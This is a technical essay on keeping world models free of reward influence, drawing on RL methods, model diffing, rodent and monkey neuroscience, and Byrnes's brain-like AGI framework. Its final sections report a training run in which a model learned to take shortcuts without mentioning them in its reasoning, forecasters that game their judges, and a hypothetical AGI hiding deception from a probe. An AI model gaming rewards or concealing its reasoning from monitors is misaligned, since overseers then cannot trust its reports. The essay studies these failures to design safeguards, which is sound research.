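The advantage $A_\ell$ is the amount by which the imagined result exceeded the value estimate, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. The full loss also encourages varied forecasts. With $\alpha$ at 0.0001, the mean score on 26 Atari games rose from 97% to 153% of human performance, although nearly all of the gain came from two games. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the agent did poorly on a pole swing-up task. The score is useless for detecting contamination because mild optimism can leave it unharmed or even improve it.

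For pessimism there is RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, designed for agents that learn only from recordings. After ordinary pretraining, its model minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda V^{\pi} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log \hat p(s', r \mid s, a)\big]$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of the current policy inside the model. The second term keeps the forecasts accurate on recorded transitions. Where there are no recordings, nothing opposes the first term, so the model makes unfamiliar actions look bad. This caution was useful. Without it, the total score on 12 sets of recordings of simulated robots fell from 826 to 694.

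RAMBO is a demanding control because most of its bias lies outside the data. A test on familiar situations would probably miss that bias, which would show that the reference set was too narrow. RAMBO's model also predicts the reward, so some of the pessimism may be in that prediction. An engineer would have to supply a fixed reward function to test the dynamics alone.

To calibrate the signed-error test, engineers could train copies of Mete and colleagues' agent with $\alpha$ set to zero and to a series of increasing values. The test's detection limit would be the smallest value it reliably detects. This calibration is only a proposal. The researchers built these models to get better agents and did not use the models to validate a test for contamination.

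### What a reward probe can show

A probe that can predict reward from the latent state is weak evidence of contamination, because reward often depends on what the camera records. If a mug in the rack earns a point, for example, any model that can forecast images of the rack will represent whether a mug is there. The probe could therefore predict reward from a model that was never trained on it.

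If a probe retrained on shuffled reward labels still scores well on held-out examples, the evaluation has a leak. This check doesn't show where real information about reward came from, so the engineer should also train the same probe on the latent state of a reward-free twin, the latent state of an untrained network, and the raw image. Only a higher score on the original model than on the reward-free twin suggests that training under reward added information about reward.

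Vakalis built such baselines into the scoring. A coordinate counted as present only if the probe's score exceeded the scores from models with no task head and from models with shuffled targets by a margin fixed in advance. In the environment where the coordinates were clearly visible in every frame, a small network could recover all of them from one image with an R-squared of about 0.998, so finding them in the latent state would have provided no information about the value head.

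A probe that finds nothing also needs checking. In the experiments on a hidden coefficient, Vakalis paired each failed probe with a control probe for a quantity that was certainly in the same latent state, and the control probes scored between 0.85 and 1. Even with such controls, a low score doesn't mean the information is absent. In another experiment, a probe for one source of information scored slightly below zero, but that source still improved the model's predictions a little.

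The probe also has to cover the whole latent state. When a task head could read both the recurrent memory and the description of the current image, the information it needed stayed in the memory, where a probe on the image description alone would have missed it. The supervision-rank results suggest that a single simple reward may add only one quantity, so the probe should test for the exact combination that earns reward.

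The world model must stay frozen while the probe trains, or the probe's gradients could create the information it is meant to find. Nijjer compared reward probes over time on an agent that trained on reward throughout, so the comparison measured what the agent retained, not what reward had added.

### Comparing a network before and after

Another way to look inside a model is to compare it with its earlier checkpoint. Language model researchers call this *model diffing*, and their methods have improved quickly.

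The simplest method subtracts the internal activity of the original network from that of the finetuned network on the same input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages this difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. The researchers then translate the average into words, or add it to the network's activity and read what the network writes. For a model finetuned on false facts about baking cakes, the difference pointed to cooking even though the web texts were unrelated. An AI agent with access to these readings identified the general aim of the finetuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

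For a world model, one could average the change in the latent state over images that contain no mugs and pass the result through the image decoder. However, mixing unrelated data into the finetuning removed most of the trace, and a robot that rehearses old recordings trains on this sort of mixture. Finding no trace in such a robot would therefore be weak evidence that its world model is uncontaminated.

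A *crosscoder* gives a more detailed comparison. It describes the activity of both networks with one shared dictionary of features, in which feature $i$ has a vector $d_i$ for each network. The relative length of the two vectors shows where the feature belongs:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{before}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{before}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{after}}\|}$$

A value of 0.5 means both networks use the feature equally, and a value near 0 means the feature appeared during the later training. If training merely doubled the length of a feature's vector, the value would be one third.

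Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes. They can use only a limited number of features at a time, and they get the most accurate description by spending these on features that are common and shared. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve most of the dictionary for differences and add a loss that applies to them alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|\Delta - (W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

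Here $\Delta$ is the difference in activity, the two $W$ matrices hold the dictionary vectors, and $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of the reserved features. Across ten finetuned language models, the method found features that changed the trained behaviour when strengthened or weakened. It performed about as well as the simpler method of subtracting activity, so its main advantage is a more detailed description.

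That last check, which researchers call steering, would mean adding a feature to the world model's latent state and rerunning the forecast. This would show whether the feature affects predictions or is just a harmless difference in representation.

The features of a rebuilt model, or of a twin that started from different random weights, do not line up by position with those of the original. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares language models from different companies, which is a harder version of this problem, using 100 million matched pairs of activations for each comparison. It also uses steering to confirm which features affect behaviour.

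All of these methods show what changed but not why. A robot that collected mugs for a year would probably develop mug features in its world model even if the reward gradients were blocked, just from working in a house full of mugs. Before-and-after comparisons are more useful for ruling causes out. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether language models can recognise flawed research proposals. One instruction-tuned model caught only 19.2% of the unsound proposals, but its base model caught just 19.0%, so most of the optimism about flawed proposals was there before instruction tuning.

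Later training does change forecasts in other cases. Cho and Koshiyama compared base and chat versions of the same models. Their score was lower for the chat version in all five Qwen pairs and higher in all four Llama pairs. The score doesn't measure optimism, but the shifts show that the effect can depend on the training recipe, so a result from one agent may not carry over to another.

### When the clean baseline gets old

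These comparisons become harder the longer the robot works. After a year, the reward-free checkpoint still describes the gripper before it wore out and the kitchen before the new hob was installed. The deployed model differs from the checkpoint mostly because it has learned about these changes, and contamination may be a small part of the difference. Old probes also become unreliable, because ordinary learning rearranges the latent states they read.

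One solution is for the engineers to keep a shadow copy of the reward-free model as the baseline and train it on the deployment log, without reward gradients, reward-based sampling or task labels. Both models then learn about the worn gripper, so the remaining differences between them come from the routes that the shadow copy excludes, plus some random variation. This roughly doubles the compute needed to train the world model but requires no extra robot.

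Relabelling is also affordable. One pass over a year of recordings costs about $200 at the prices assumed for rebuilding a billion-parameter model, so five seeds with each of two reward functions would cost about $2,000.

A robot that already blocks reward gradients, samples evenly and hides the task label is almost guaranteed to pass both of these tests, because its shadow copy will be nearly identical to the deployed model. Reward can still influence the model, mainly through the choice of data, which a shared log can't reveal.

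A true twin for that route is a second robot that works in an identical house for a year under a different reward. In a simulator, this requires only computing time. A manufacturer with many robots could randomly assign them different jobs and compare the groups, using enough homes that the differences between them average out. With one robot, engineers could compare a model trained on its working hours with a model trained on its exploration, if both use the same number of examples from the same months.

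They could also run a short experiment in the same house. The robot would collect mugs for one week and water plants for the next, and two copies of the current model would each train on one of the weeks. Repeating this several times, with the order reversed half the time, would separate the effect of the reward from ordinary variation between weeks. Multiplying the one-week result by 52 would not give the effect of a year, because some differences shrink as both models run out of new things to learn, while others grow as each model forgets the rooms its robot no longer visits.

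## Reward and the learning of world models in animal brains

Animals have no separate pretraining stage. A rat learns about its surroundings while it searches for food, so its brain faces the kitchen robot's problem throughout its life. Experiments on rats, mice and monkeys show that much of an animal's predictive learning needs no food or water reward, but that reward can change how the brain represents a sound, a picture or a place.

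Reward could cause such a change in several ways. It could supply the learning signal itself, as the gradient from a reward head does. It could raise the learning rate, so that the brain learns more from rewarded experiences. It could draw attention to a stimulus, or it could change the animal's behaviour and therefore what the animal senses.

### Rats that learned a maze without food

In 1929 the psychologist Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end of the maze from the first day, another from the third day, and the last from the seventh. The two later groups made many wrong turns until they found food, and far fewer soon afterwards.

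Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a longer version in 1930. The error counts below are approximate and come from a teaching page, UCF's *Psych in Real Life*.

| Group | Food at the end of the maze | Wrong turns per run |
|---|---|---|
| Always fed | Every day | Fell fastest |
| Never fed | Never | About 20 on day 7, still over 15 after day 12 |
| Fed late | From day 11 | About 20 on day 7, level with the always-fed group on day 12 |

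The rats in the late group had found food only once before they caught up. If food had to strengthen each correct turn separately, they should have needed about as many fed runs as the always-fed rats. Tolman concluded that they had already formed a map of the maze but had lacked a reason to use it. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, and it resembles training a world model without reward and then adding a reward head.

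According to Ormrod (2008), the late group later did better than the always-fed group. Ten days of wandering may have taught the late group about parts of the maze that the always-fed rats soon stopped visiting, but the experiment didn't test this.

The unfed rats also improved a little before any food appeared, so they may not have been truly unrewarded. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and criticised the common claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. Getting out of the maze may be a reward, for example. Taniuchi, Ohgi and Nishikawa, in *Returning to home cage serves as an effective reward for maze learning*, found that rats whose maze led straight to their home cage learned it about as well as hungry rats whose maze led to food. Rats that an experimenter lifted out by hand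 did significantly worse. A behaviourist could therefore argue that a weak reward had taught Tolman's rats the route, and that food only made them hurry.

A 1949 experiment by John Seward is harder to explain this way. Seward let rats explore a T-shaped maze with one white arm and one black arm for half an hour. He didn't remove them when they reached the end of an arm, so leaving the maze couldn't reward either choice. When he later put food in one arm, these rats learned to go there much faster than rats that had never explored the maze. But they may have learned faster because they were calmer in a familiar place.

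Curiosity is another possible reward. Keller and colleagues argue that animals explore and play out of an internal motivation whose function is to build a world model for later use. On this view, the unfed rats resembled an agent that trains on an exploration bonus, because they learned without a task reward but still had an internal one.

Maze experiments also can't show which part of the brain did the learning. In a 1982 study, rats without a neocortex did as well as normal rats on a latent-learning task involving the taste of salt.

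### Mouse visual cortex with and without reward

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, recorded directly from the brains of mice. Each mouse ran on a floating ball, with its head fixed in place, through virtual corridors four metres long. The walls of one corridor might show part of a photograph of leaves, and those of another a pattern of circles. A sound played at a random point in each corridor, and in one of the two, thirsty mice could get water after the sound. After about two weeks, they had learned to lick in anticipation only in that corridor.

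A second group of mice ran through the same corridors, with the same sounds, for similar periods. These mice weren't thirsty and got no water. A third group saw only striped gratings, to control for getting used to the apparatus.

Zhong and colleagues moved the corridor at a constant 60 cm per second whenever a mouse ran fast enough, and kept it still otherwise. They also excluded periods when a mouse wasn't running, such as pauses to drink. The rewarded and unrewarded mice therefore saw much the same things, which largely rules out behaviour as the cause of any difference between them. This comparison is close to the test of training twin world models on a shared log.

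Each recording covered between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons. For each neuron, the researchers calculated how well its activity distinguished the two corridors:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\tfrac12(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the neuron's average activity in the two corridors, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations. A neuron counted as selective if $d'$ was at least 0.3 in either direction. If activity followed a bell curve with equal spread in both corridors, a neuron at this threshold would be more active in its preferred corridor in only about 58% of random comparisons. This is a low threshold, but the pattern of results did not depend on its exact value.

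| Visual region | Mice with reward | Mice without reward |
|---|---|---|
| Medial areas | Many new selective neurons | Many new selective neurons |
| Anterior areas | Changed, with a signal that predicts reward | No comparable change |
| Lateral areas | No change in selectivity | No change in selectivity |
| Primary visual cortex (V1) | Little overall change | Little overall change, with a small decrease in the medial part |

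The medial areas didn't change in this way in the mice that saw gratings, so the change depended on the pictures. But the comparison included only four rewarded and nine unrewarded mice, so it could have missed a modest effect of reward.

A later stage of the experiment gives better evidence that the learning signal didn't come from the water. The researchers added a second leaf corridor, made from different parts of the same photograph, and never rewarded it. Rewarded mice licked there at first but stopped after about a week of training. During that time, more neurons in the medial areas came to distinguish the two leaf corridors, in both rewarded and unrewarded mice. The unrewarded mice got no water in either corridor, so errors in predicting water could not have caused this change in their brains.

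Reward did affect activity in the anterior areas. In rewarded mice only, a group of neurons became active in the corridor with water and fell silent when the water arrived. Their activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick and dropped after the sound, when licking increased, so they weren't just controlling the tongue. In the second leaf corridor, they were more active on runs when the mouse licked than on runs when it didn't. After the mice had learned that this corridor had no water, the neurons' activity there was suppressed.

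The anterior areas therefore contained something like a value head, while the medial areas learned much the same features with or without it. This doesn't prove that the brain keeps reward signals out of the medial areas. Zhong and colleagues compared groups of mice but did not switch the anterior signal on or off, and reward may have affected features they didn't measure.

The unrewarded mice may also have had some dopamine signals. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that helps animals learn from reward, but the neurons that release it also respond to new stimuli, and the corridors were new at first. The result shows that mice can learn without a water reward but, as with latent learning in rats, it doesn't show that they can learn without any reward signals in the brain.

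The changes were more in the mouse's equivalent of an encoder than in its dynamics predictor. The order in which neurons fired along one leaf corridor did not carry over to the other, but their activity still separated leaves from circles, so they were responding to visual features rather than a memorised route. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* also supports the idea of self-supervised learning in this part of the brain. A network trained with a self-supervised objective predicted neural activity in mouse visual cortex more accurately than the other artificial networks in that study. But a network can develop features similar to a brain's without learning them in the same way.

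Zhong and colleagues then tested whether unrewarded experience was useful. They gave 11 new mice ten days in the corridors without water, seven mice ten days with gratings, and five mice no pretraining. All the mice then spent five days learning which corridor had water. On the first day they had to lick to get the water, only the mice pretrained in the corridors learned to tell them apart. By the fifth day, all three groups did this well. Reward-free experience sped up learning but gave no clear advantage by the end, at least on this easy task, which used the same pictures as the corridor pretraining.

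### A tone that predicts dopamine

Direct stimulation of dopamine neurons gives some of the best evidence that reward can reshape the cortex. In an experiment published in 2001, neuroscientists in San Francisco played a 9-kHz tone to seven rats and, about half a second to a second later, stimulated the *ventral tegmental area* (VTA). The VTA lies deep in the brain, and its dopamine neurons send fibres to much of the cortex. After 20 daily two-hour sessions, the researchers mapped which tones each part of the auditory cortex responded to most strongly.

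Tones near 9 kHz occupied 23.4% of the primary auditory cortex in untreated rats and 33.4% in trained ones. The cortex's total area was about the same in both groups (1.24 and 1.21 mm²), so the area for 9 kHz grew from about 0.29 to 0.40 mm² while the areas for other tones, such as 5.9 and 13.6 kHz, shrank. A reward loss has a similar effect on an encoder with limited capacity. A neighbouring auditory area, which responded poorly to tones in untreated rats, also became sharply tuned to 9 kHz.

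Neither the tone alone, tested in four rats, nor the stimulation alone, tested in two, caused significant changes. Three more rats received both after the researchers gave them drugs that block dopamine receptors, and their auditory cortex looked like that of untreated rats. This shows that dopamine was needed, but not where it acted, because the drugs acted throughout the body. The VTA also influences other brain regions that can change the cortex, so dopamine may have worked indirectly.

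The rats did not control when the tones played, so reward couldn't have acted by changing what they heard. It might have supplied the learning signal or changed the rate of learning. A test of timing helps describe the effect. The researchers played a 4-kHz tone before each stimulation and a 9-kHz tone after it to another three rats. The area for 4 kHz grew, while the area for 9 kHz shrank. The brain must therefore keep some trace of a sound until the dopamine arrives. A common model of this kind of learning is

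$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, m\, e_{ij}$$

where $e_{ij}$ is a fading trace of recent activity at the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $m$ is the strength of the dopamine signal. The same $m$ applies to many connections at once. A gradient, in contrast, would give each connection its own correction.

A change in the rate of learning is therefore the simpler explanation, though the experiment can't rule out a more specific signal. In an artificial agent, $m$ would correspond to a sample weight that depends on reward, which a stop-gradient would not block.

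Exposure alone changed the medial visual areas in Zhong and colleagues' mice but had no significant effect in these rats, possibly because the studies measured different kinds of brain area. Even in the mice, exposure caused little overall change in the primary visual cortex. The brain also has much less to learn from a simple tone than from a photograph of leaves, and the rats' artificial stimulation may have been stronger and more regular than the signals that follow a drop of water.

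Natural rewards can also affect primary areas. *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex* (Henschke, Dylda and colleagues, 2020) reports such an effect in mice. Zhong and colleagues note that some earlier studies found more selective neurons in primary visual cortex after training, while others, like theirs, did not. They suggest that differences in the tasks or in how responses were measured may explain the disagreement.

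### Separating reward from attention

An animal may pay more attention to a stimulus that predicts reward, and attention can improve learning without any direct effect of reward on the cortex. Researchers have tried to separate the effect of attention from the direct effect of reward in macaques by making the rewarded stimulus irrelevant to the animal's task.

*Ventral midbrain stimulation induces perceptual learning and cortical plasticity in primates* (Arsenault and Vanduffel, 2019) paired VTA stimulation with a visual stimulus of this kind, and brain scans afterwards showed increased activity. Scans measure neural activity only indirectly, so *Stimulation of the ventral tegmental area induces visual cortical plasticity* recorded from neurons while monkeys concentrated on a difficult, unrelated task. As the title indicates, the pairing changed the visual cortex at the level of neurons too.

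These results make deliberate attention an unlikely explanation. They fit earlier work that *Ventral tegmental area activation promotes firing precision and strength through circuit inhibition* cites, in which pairing a stimulus with reward led to visual learning without attention. But the stimulation itself might briefly draw attention to whatever the monkey has just seen, even while the monkey is doing a hard task elsewhere on the screen.

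### More place cells near the reward

The hippocampus, a brain region, contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. Together they form a map that the brain could use to predict where a path leads. In many experiments with rats and mice, more place cells fire near places where the animal regularly finds a reward than elsewhere.

Such a map is probably more precise near the reward. If the cells' errors are independent, doubling the number of cells in one spot reduces the error of position estimates there by about 30%, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cells. The value-weighted loss that Voelcker and colleagues studied similarly makes a model more accurate where errors affect value.

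Reward may affect place cells in several ways at once. An animal tends to slow down and linger near food, so it gets more experience of that place. It may also pay more attention there, and dopamine may strengthen recently active connections. Researchers can reduce the effect of behaviour by comparing places where the animal spent equal time at similar speeds, or by moving it through a virtual corridor at a fixed speed, as Zhong and colleagues did. If there are still extra place cells near the reward, attention and dopamine remain possible causes.

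Having more place cells near food doesn't necessarily distort an animal's predictions about other places. As with an artificial world model, the risk is greater when capacity is limited, because the rest of the map may then be too coarse to represent two doorways as different places.

### Two memory systems and replay

Brains also have to avoid catastrophic forgetting. According to the theory of *complementary learning systems*, they do this by using two kinds of memory. As Alyahya and colleagues summarise it, the hippocampus quickly records recent episodes, while the neocortex slowly extracts general knowledge from them. The hippocampus replays its recordings during rest and sleep, which lets the cortex learn from old and new experiences together. Alyahya and colleagues note that the cortex's slowly learned knowledge can be interpreted as a predictive world model, and they base the replay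 buffer of their ARROW agent on this division between fast and slow memory.

A single estimate shows why one learning rate isn't enough. Suppose an animal estimates the chance $w$ of finding food in a certain place, and updates it after each visit, with $y = 1$ for food and $y = 0$ for none:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y-w)$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, one visit closes half the gap between the estimate and the latest result, but after ten more visits, that visit has less than 0.1% of its original influence. With $\eta = 0.001$, the estimate reflects roughly the last thousand visits, but a single important visit hardly changes it. A fast memory can store that visit at once and replay it later. Five hundred replays would close about 39% of the gap in the slow estimate, and mixing them with replays of other visits would protect the older knowledge.

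The theory also requires the hippocampus to store similar episodes in patterns that overlap very little, so that recording today's breakfast doesn't overwrite yesterday's. Patterns in the cortex overlap more, which helps it generalise but makes it vulnerable to forgetting. It therefore needs slow, mixed practice, just as the robot had to train on gas and induction hobs together.

Replay gives reward another way into the cortex. In recordings from rats, hippocampal cells that represent recent paths were more active after runs that ended in a reward than after runs that did not. As with sample weights in an artificial world model, extra replay biases the forecast if it depends on the outcome. Suppose a place has food on half of all visits. If the hippocampus replays the successful visits three times as often as the others, the slow estimate will approach

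$$\frac{3 \times 0.5}{3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

The recordings show that reward can increase replay, but not that the cortex's predictions become too optimistic. The brain might correct for the extra replay, or it might use some replays for something other than prediction.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. Replay can run through a path forwards or backwards. When researchers increased the reward at one end of a track, rats' backward replays became more frequent, while forward replays changed little. Backward replay is well suited to passing value from a reward to the steps that led there, so it may mainly train the brain's value estimates. Replay also does not always favour what the animal wants most. When rats could choose between food and water, replay tended towards the option they currently needed less, which would help to preserve knowledge they were using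 less.

### Partial separation

The brain seems to separate reward from prediction partly by region and partly by the kind of signal. In mice, the medial visual areas could learn without a water reward, while a signal predicting the reward appeared in the anterior areas. This gives some support to Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem that supplies its rewards. But dopamine neurons project to much of the cortex, and in rats, stimulating them changed which sounds the auditory cortex represented. The brain therefore separates reward from prediction much less strictly than an agent that uses a stop-gradient and reward-independent replay.

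None of these experiments measured reward contamination by comparing the predictions of animals given different rewards. An experiment with Zhong and colleagues' apparatus could come close. Researchers could reward half the mice with water in the leaf corridor and the other half in the circle corridor, while showing both groups a third, unrewarded corridor equally often. They could then change the order of the pictures in the third corridor and compare how strongly each group's neurons responded. A difference between the groups would suggest that reward had affected predictions unrelated to it. Blocking dopamine in the medial areas of some mice would help show whether dopamine was responsible.

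## What a reward-free world model would do for the alignment of brain-like AGI

Alignment is the problem of building an AI system that pursues the goals its designers intend. A brain-like AGI would keep learning under reward for as long as it ran, so its designers would have to decide how much to let reward affect its beliefs. Steven Byrnes's account of the brain suggests that blocking reward gradients would be the easy part of keeping the AGI's world model reward-agnostic.

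### Byrnes's two subsystems

*Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the striatum. Its signals are useless at first and improve with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies. It runs reflexes and supplies rewards, such as the reward for eating when hungry.

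The cortex builds a world model by predicting incoming sensory signals and correcting its errors. It also generates thoughts, which in Byrnes's usage include plans and memories. Other learned circuits predict what each thought will lead to, such as a sweet taste, and the steering subsystem uses these predictions to give the thought an overall rating, called *valence*. If the valence is high, the thought persists and can lead to action, and if it is low, the cortex replaces it with another. The same part of the brain therefore serves as both world model and policy, so there is no obvious place for a stop-gradient.

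The steering subsystem can't read the world model directly, because the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent debt or soy sauce, so it needs simple senses of its own. For example, a mouse's brainstem can detect an expanding dark shape overhead, which may be a bird, and make the mouse run. The steering subsystem also uses what actually happened to keep correcting the circuits that read the cortex, whereas the space robots' frozen reward heads got no such correction.

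A brain-like AGI would use the same learning algorithm throughout its life. Whether in its first week or after years at work, it would revise its world model in the same way when two of its expectations contradicted each other. Byrnes considers this continued learning essential for capability but bad for safety, since an AGI that tries to be helpful today might no longer try after six months of new ideas. A company could copy a trained AGI a thousand times and give each copy a different job. Each copy would keep learning, so the company would soon have a thousand different world models to check.

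A brain-like AGI's learning would not be strictly reward-free even at the start of its life. Byrnes expects it to need an innate curiosity drive early on, and perhaps a drive to attend to things like human speech, because curiosity alone might leave it looking for ever deeper patterns in clouds. These drives are internal rewards, like the exploration bonuses in Keller and colleagues' pretraining.

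Neuroscientists disagree about much of this. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes notes that most evolutionary psychologists would reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think it contains innate modules. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes's synthesis, but its author had earlier proposed that evolution built many specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. If that proposal is right, a world model trained only on prediction would be less brain-like than Byrnes's account implies.

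### Choosing what to think about

In this picture, desires don't directly overwrite beliefs, but they do influence where people look for evidence. However much the owner of a wallet wants it to be full of cash, one look inside corrects the prediction (Byrnes, 2023, *Valence & Beliefs*). But someone who wants to believe that a political group is violent can search for news about its violent members and read the top 50 stories. Ordinary predictive learning from those stories will then produce the belief.

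The same selection applies to thoughts. An engineer who has designed a widget will enjoy thinking about how it might succeed. Thinking about how it might fail is unpleasant, so the engineer is likely to stop early or never start.

Suppose there are ten considerations in favour of the widget and ten against, and each doubles the odds in its direction. Someone who examined all twenty would end up at even odds. An AGI that examined eight of the favourable ones and only three of the unfavourable ones would arrive at

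$$\frac{2^8}{2^3} = 32 \text{ to } 1,$$

or a 97% chance of success. No reward gradient is involved, and every step would be sound if the eleven considerations were a random sample. The AGI could correct the result if its world model also represented why it had stopped looking. Otherwise it makes the same kind of mistake as the agent that learned about hugs without knowing which bears it had chosen to hug.

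Fast feedback limits the problem. Byrnes points out that few people fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong, whereas wrong beliefs about politics rarely hurt the believer. Similarly, an AGI's forecast about a slipping mug is tested within a second, but its forecast that people will be glad of some policy in ten years may not be tested until it is too late. Its forecasts are therefore likely to be most biased on some of the questions that matter most for safety.

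Valence also affects beliefs by a second route. Byrnes argues that the brain treats it as one more sense, like hunger or balance, and learns to predict it. The prediction loss then includes a term for valence $v$ alongside the term for ordinary observations $o$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \|\hat o - o\|^2 + \mu\,(\hat v - v)^2$$

Even if a designer set the reward loss to zero and put a stop-gradient under every head, valence would still shape the latent states, because it is now part of the data the world model learns from.

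Valence can change which things the model treats as similar. Suppose a robot groups objects by squared distance, and its physical measurements put a dirty mug at a distance of 1 from a clean mug and 3 from a dirty plate, so it groups the two mugs together. If dirty dishes earn points and have a valence one unit higher than clean ones, the distance between the mugs grows to $1+\mu$, where $\mu$ is the weight on valence, while the dirty mug and the dirty plate stay 3 apart. Once $\mu$ exceeds 2, the robot groups the dirty mug with the plate. Byrnes thinks human concepts such as "pest" and "flourishing" depend on valence in this way.

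Engineers could leave valence out of the world model's inputs. But Byrnes suspects that the brain includes it for a good reason, since categories that reflect what is good or bad are useful for making decisions. Without valence as an input, an AGI would also find it harder to predict its own behaviour.

Byrnes doubts that any practical design could avoid these effects entirely. If an AGI can use its full intelligence to decide what to study, its desires will influence what it learns. If it can't, Byrnes finds it hard to believe that it could do innovative science at a human level. The 2023 post gives GPT-4 as an example of a system that can't decide what to study in this way. Language models now work as agents that choose their own searches and tool calls, so the best current systems are closer to the kind whose desires influence what they learn. Byrnes still expects a sufficiently capable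 AGI to see the value of accurate beliefs and to learn habits that correct most of the distortion.

In a reply to *Valence & Beliefs*, Carl Shulman suggests building agents whose only drive, apart from short-range prediction, is to do well in forecasting tournaments. Such an agent would have a reason to look for bad news. But it would also gain by making events easier to predict, an incentive that ordinary prediction training doesn't create. Scoring it only on questions it can't influence would reduce this problem, but would leave out forecasts about its own plans.

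### Language models use one network for both jobs

In a language-model agent, the world model and the policy are usually the same network. Given the history $s_{\le t}$, it can choose an action or predict the result of one, and both depend on the same parameters $\theta$:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{\le t}), \qquad \hat s_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{\le t}, a_t)$$

Developers first train the network to predict text, then train it on human preferences or success at tasks. This second stage, post-training, changes $\theta$, so it can change the forecasts too. A stop-gradient can't separate the two jobs because there is no boundary between them.

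A language model learns how to behave even in a reward-free stage, because its predictions of text are its behaviour. It writes like a person without ever receiving a reward, and it picks up human habits and aims along with human knowledge. By contrast, Byrnes notes that MuZero would output random moves forever if its reward were always zero. He credits imitation of humans for much of language models' tendency to follow instructions sensibly, and doesn't expect brain-like AGI to benefit from it.

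Deployed language models usually keep their weights fixed during use and take in new information through the text they are given, so they don't learn continually as brains do. Developers change the weights in separate rounds of training. If those rounds use records from deployment, they form a slow version of the continual loop, in which developers can pause to test each new model before releasing it.

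*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) adds a prediction stage before the task-reward stage. The agent first acts in its environment and records what happens. It then practises writing out some reasoning and predicting the next state. It earns a reward of 1 if a separate, fixed network rates the prediction as close enough in meaning to the real result, and 0 otherwise. This stage uses no information about whether the agent completed its task.

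Tests of the method used a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and an 8-billion-parameter model on $\tau^2$-Bench, where the agent handles customer-service problems.

| Training | ALFWorld | $\tau^2$-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Predicting the next state word for word | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Rewarded prediction | 32.6 | 38.8 |
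| Task reward only | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Rewarded prediction, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Rewarded prediction improved the agents even before they received any task reward. A control rewarded only for using the right format scored just 15.1 on ALFWorld, so most of the gain came from learning to predict. The method also caused less forgetting than word-for-word prediction. After training on ALFWorld, the score on a general-knowledge test fell by 2.4 points, compared with 10.1.

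Training a forecaster by reinforcement has a drawback for oversight, though, because the forecast that earns the most reward may not reflect the actual odds. Suppose a knife is on the countertop in 60% of kitchens and in a drawer in the rest. Ordinary prediction training teaches a model to give each answer at those rates, for an average reward of $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Always answering "countertop" earns 0.6. A model that fully learned to maximize this reward would never predict a fire that had a 1% chance of happening. The researchers' method penalizes moving too far from the original model, which should limit this effect.

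A forecaster can also learn to exploit whatever scores it. When the researchers replaced the fixed measure with a language model that awarded partial credit, the ALFWorld score fell to 3.6. They found that such judges sometimes reward responses that game the scoring. Training a model to predict therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate world model if the model can exploit the judge that scores its predictions.

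The later task-reward stage updates the same weights, so the finished agent's forecasts are no longer isolated from task reward. A developer who wanted an isolated forecaster could save a copy of the network before that stage and query it separately, but would then have to run two models.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported that training pressure had accidentally reached something overseers rely on. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

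Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the model used 61% fewer words associated with shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google removed the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. These results suggest that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts but did little to stop it taking them. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over.

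The case for isolating a world model from reward is similar to the case for isolating written reasoning. Suppose engineers attach a deception probe to an AGI's world model and penalize the AGI whenever the probe detects deception. If the penalty's gradient reaches the encoder, the easiest way to avoid the penalty may be to represent deception in a form the probe can't detect. A stop-gradient between the probe and the latent state prevents this.

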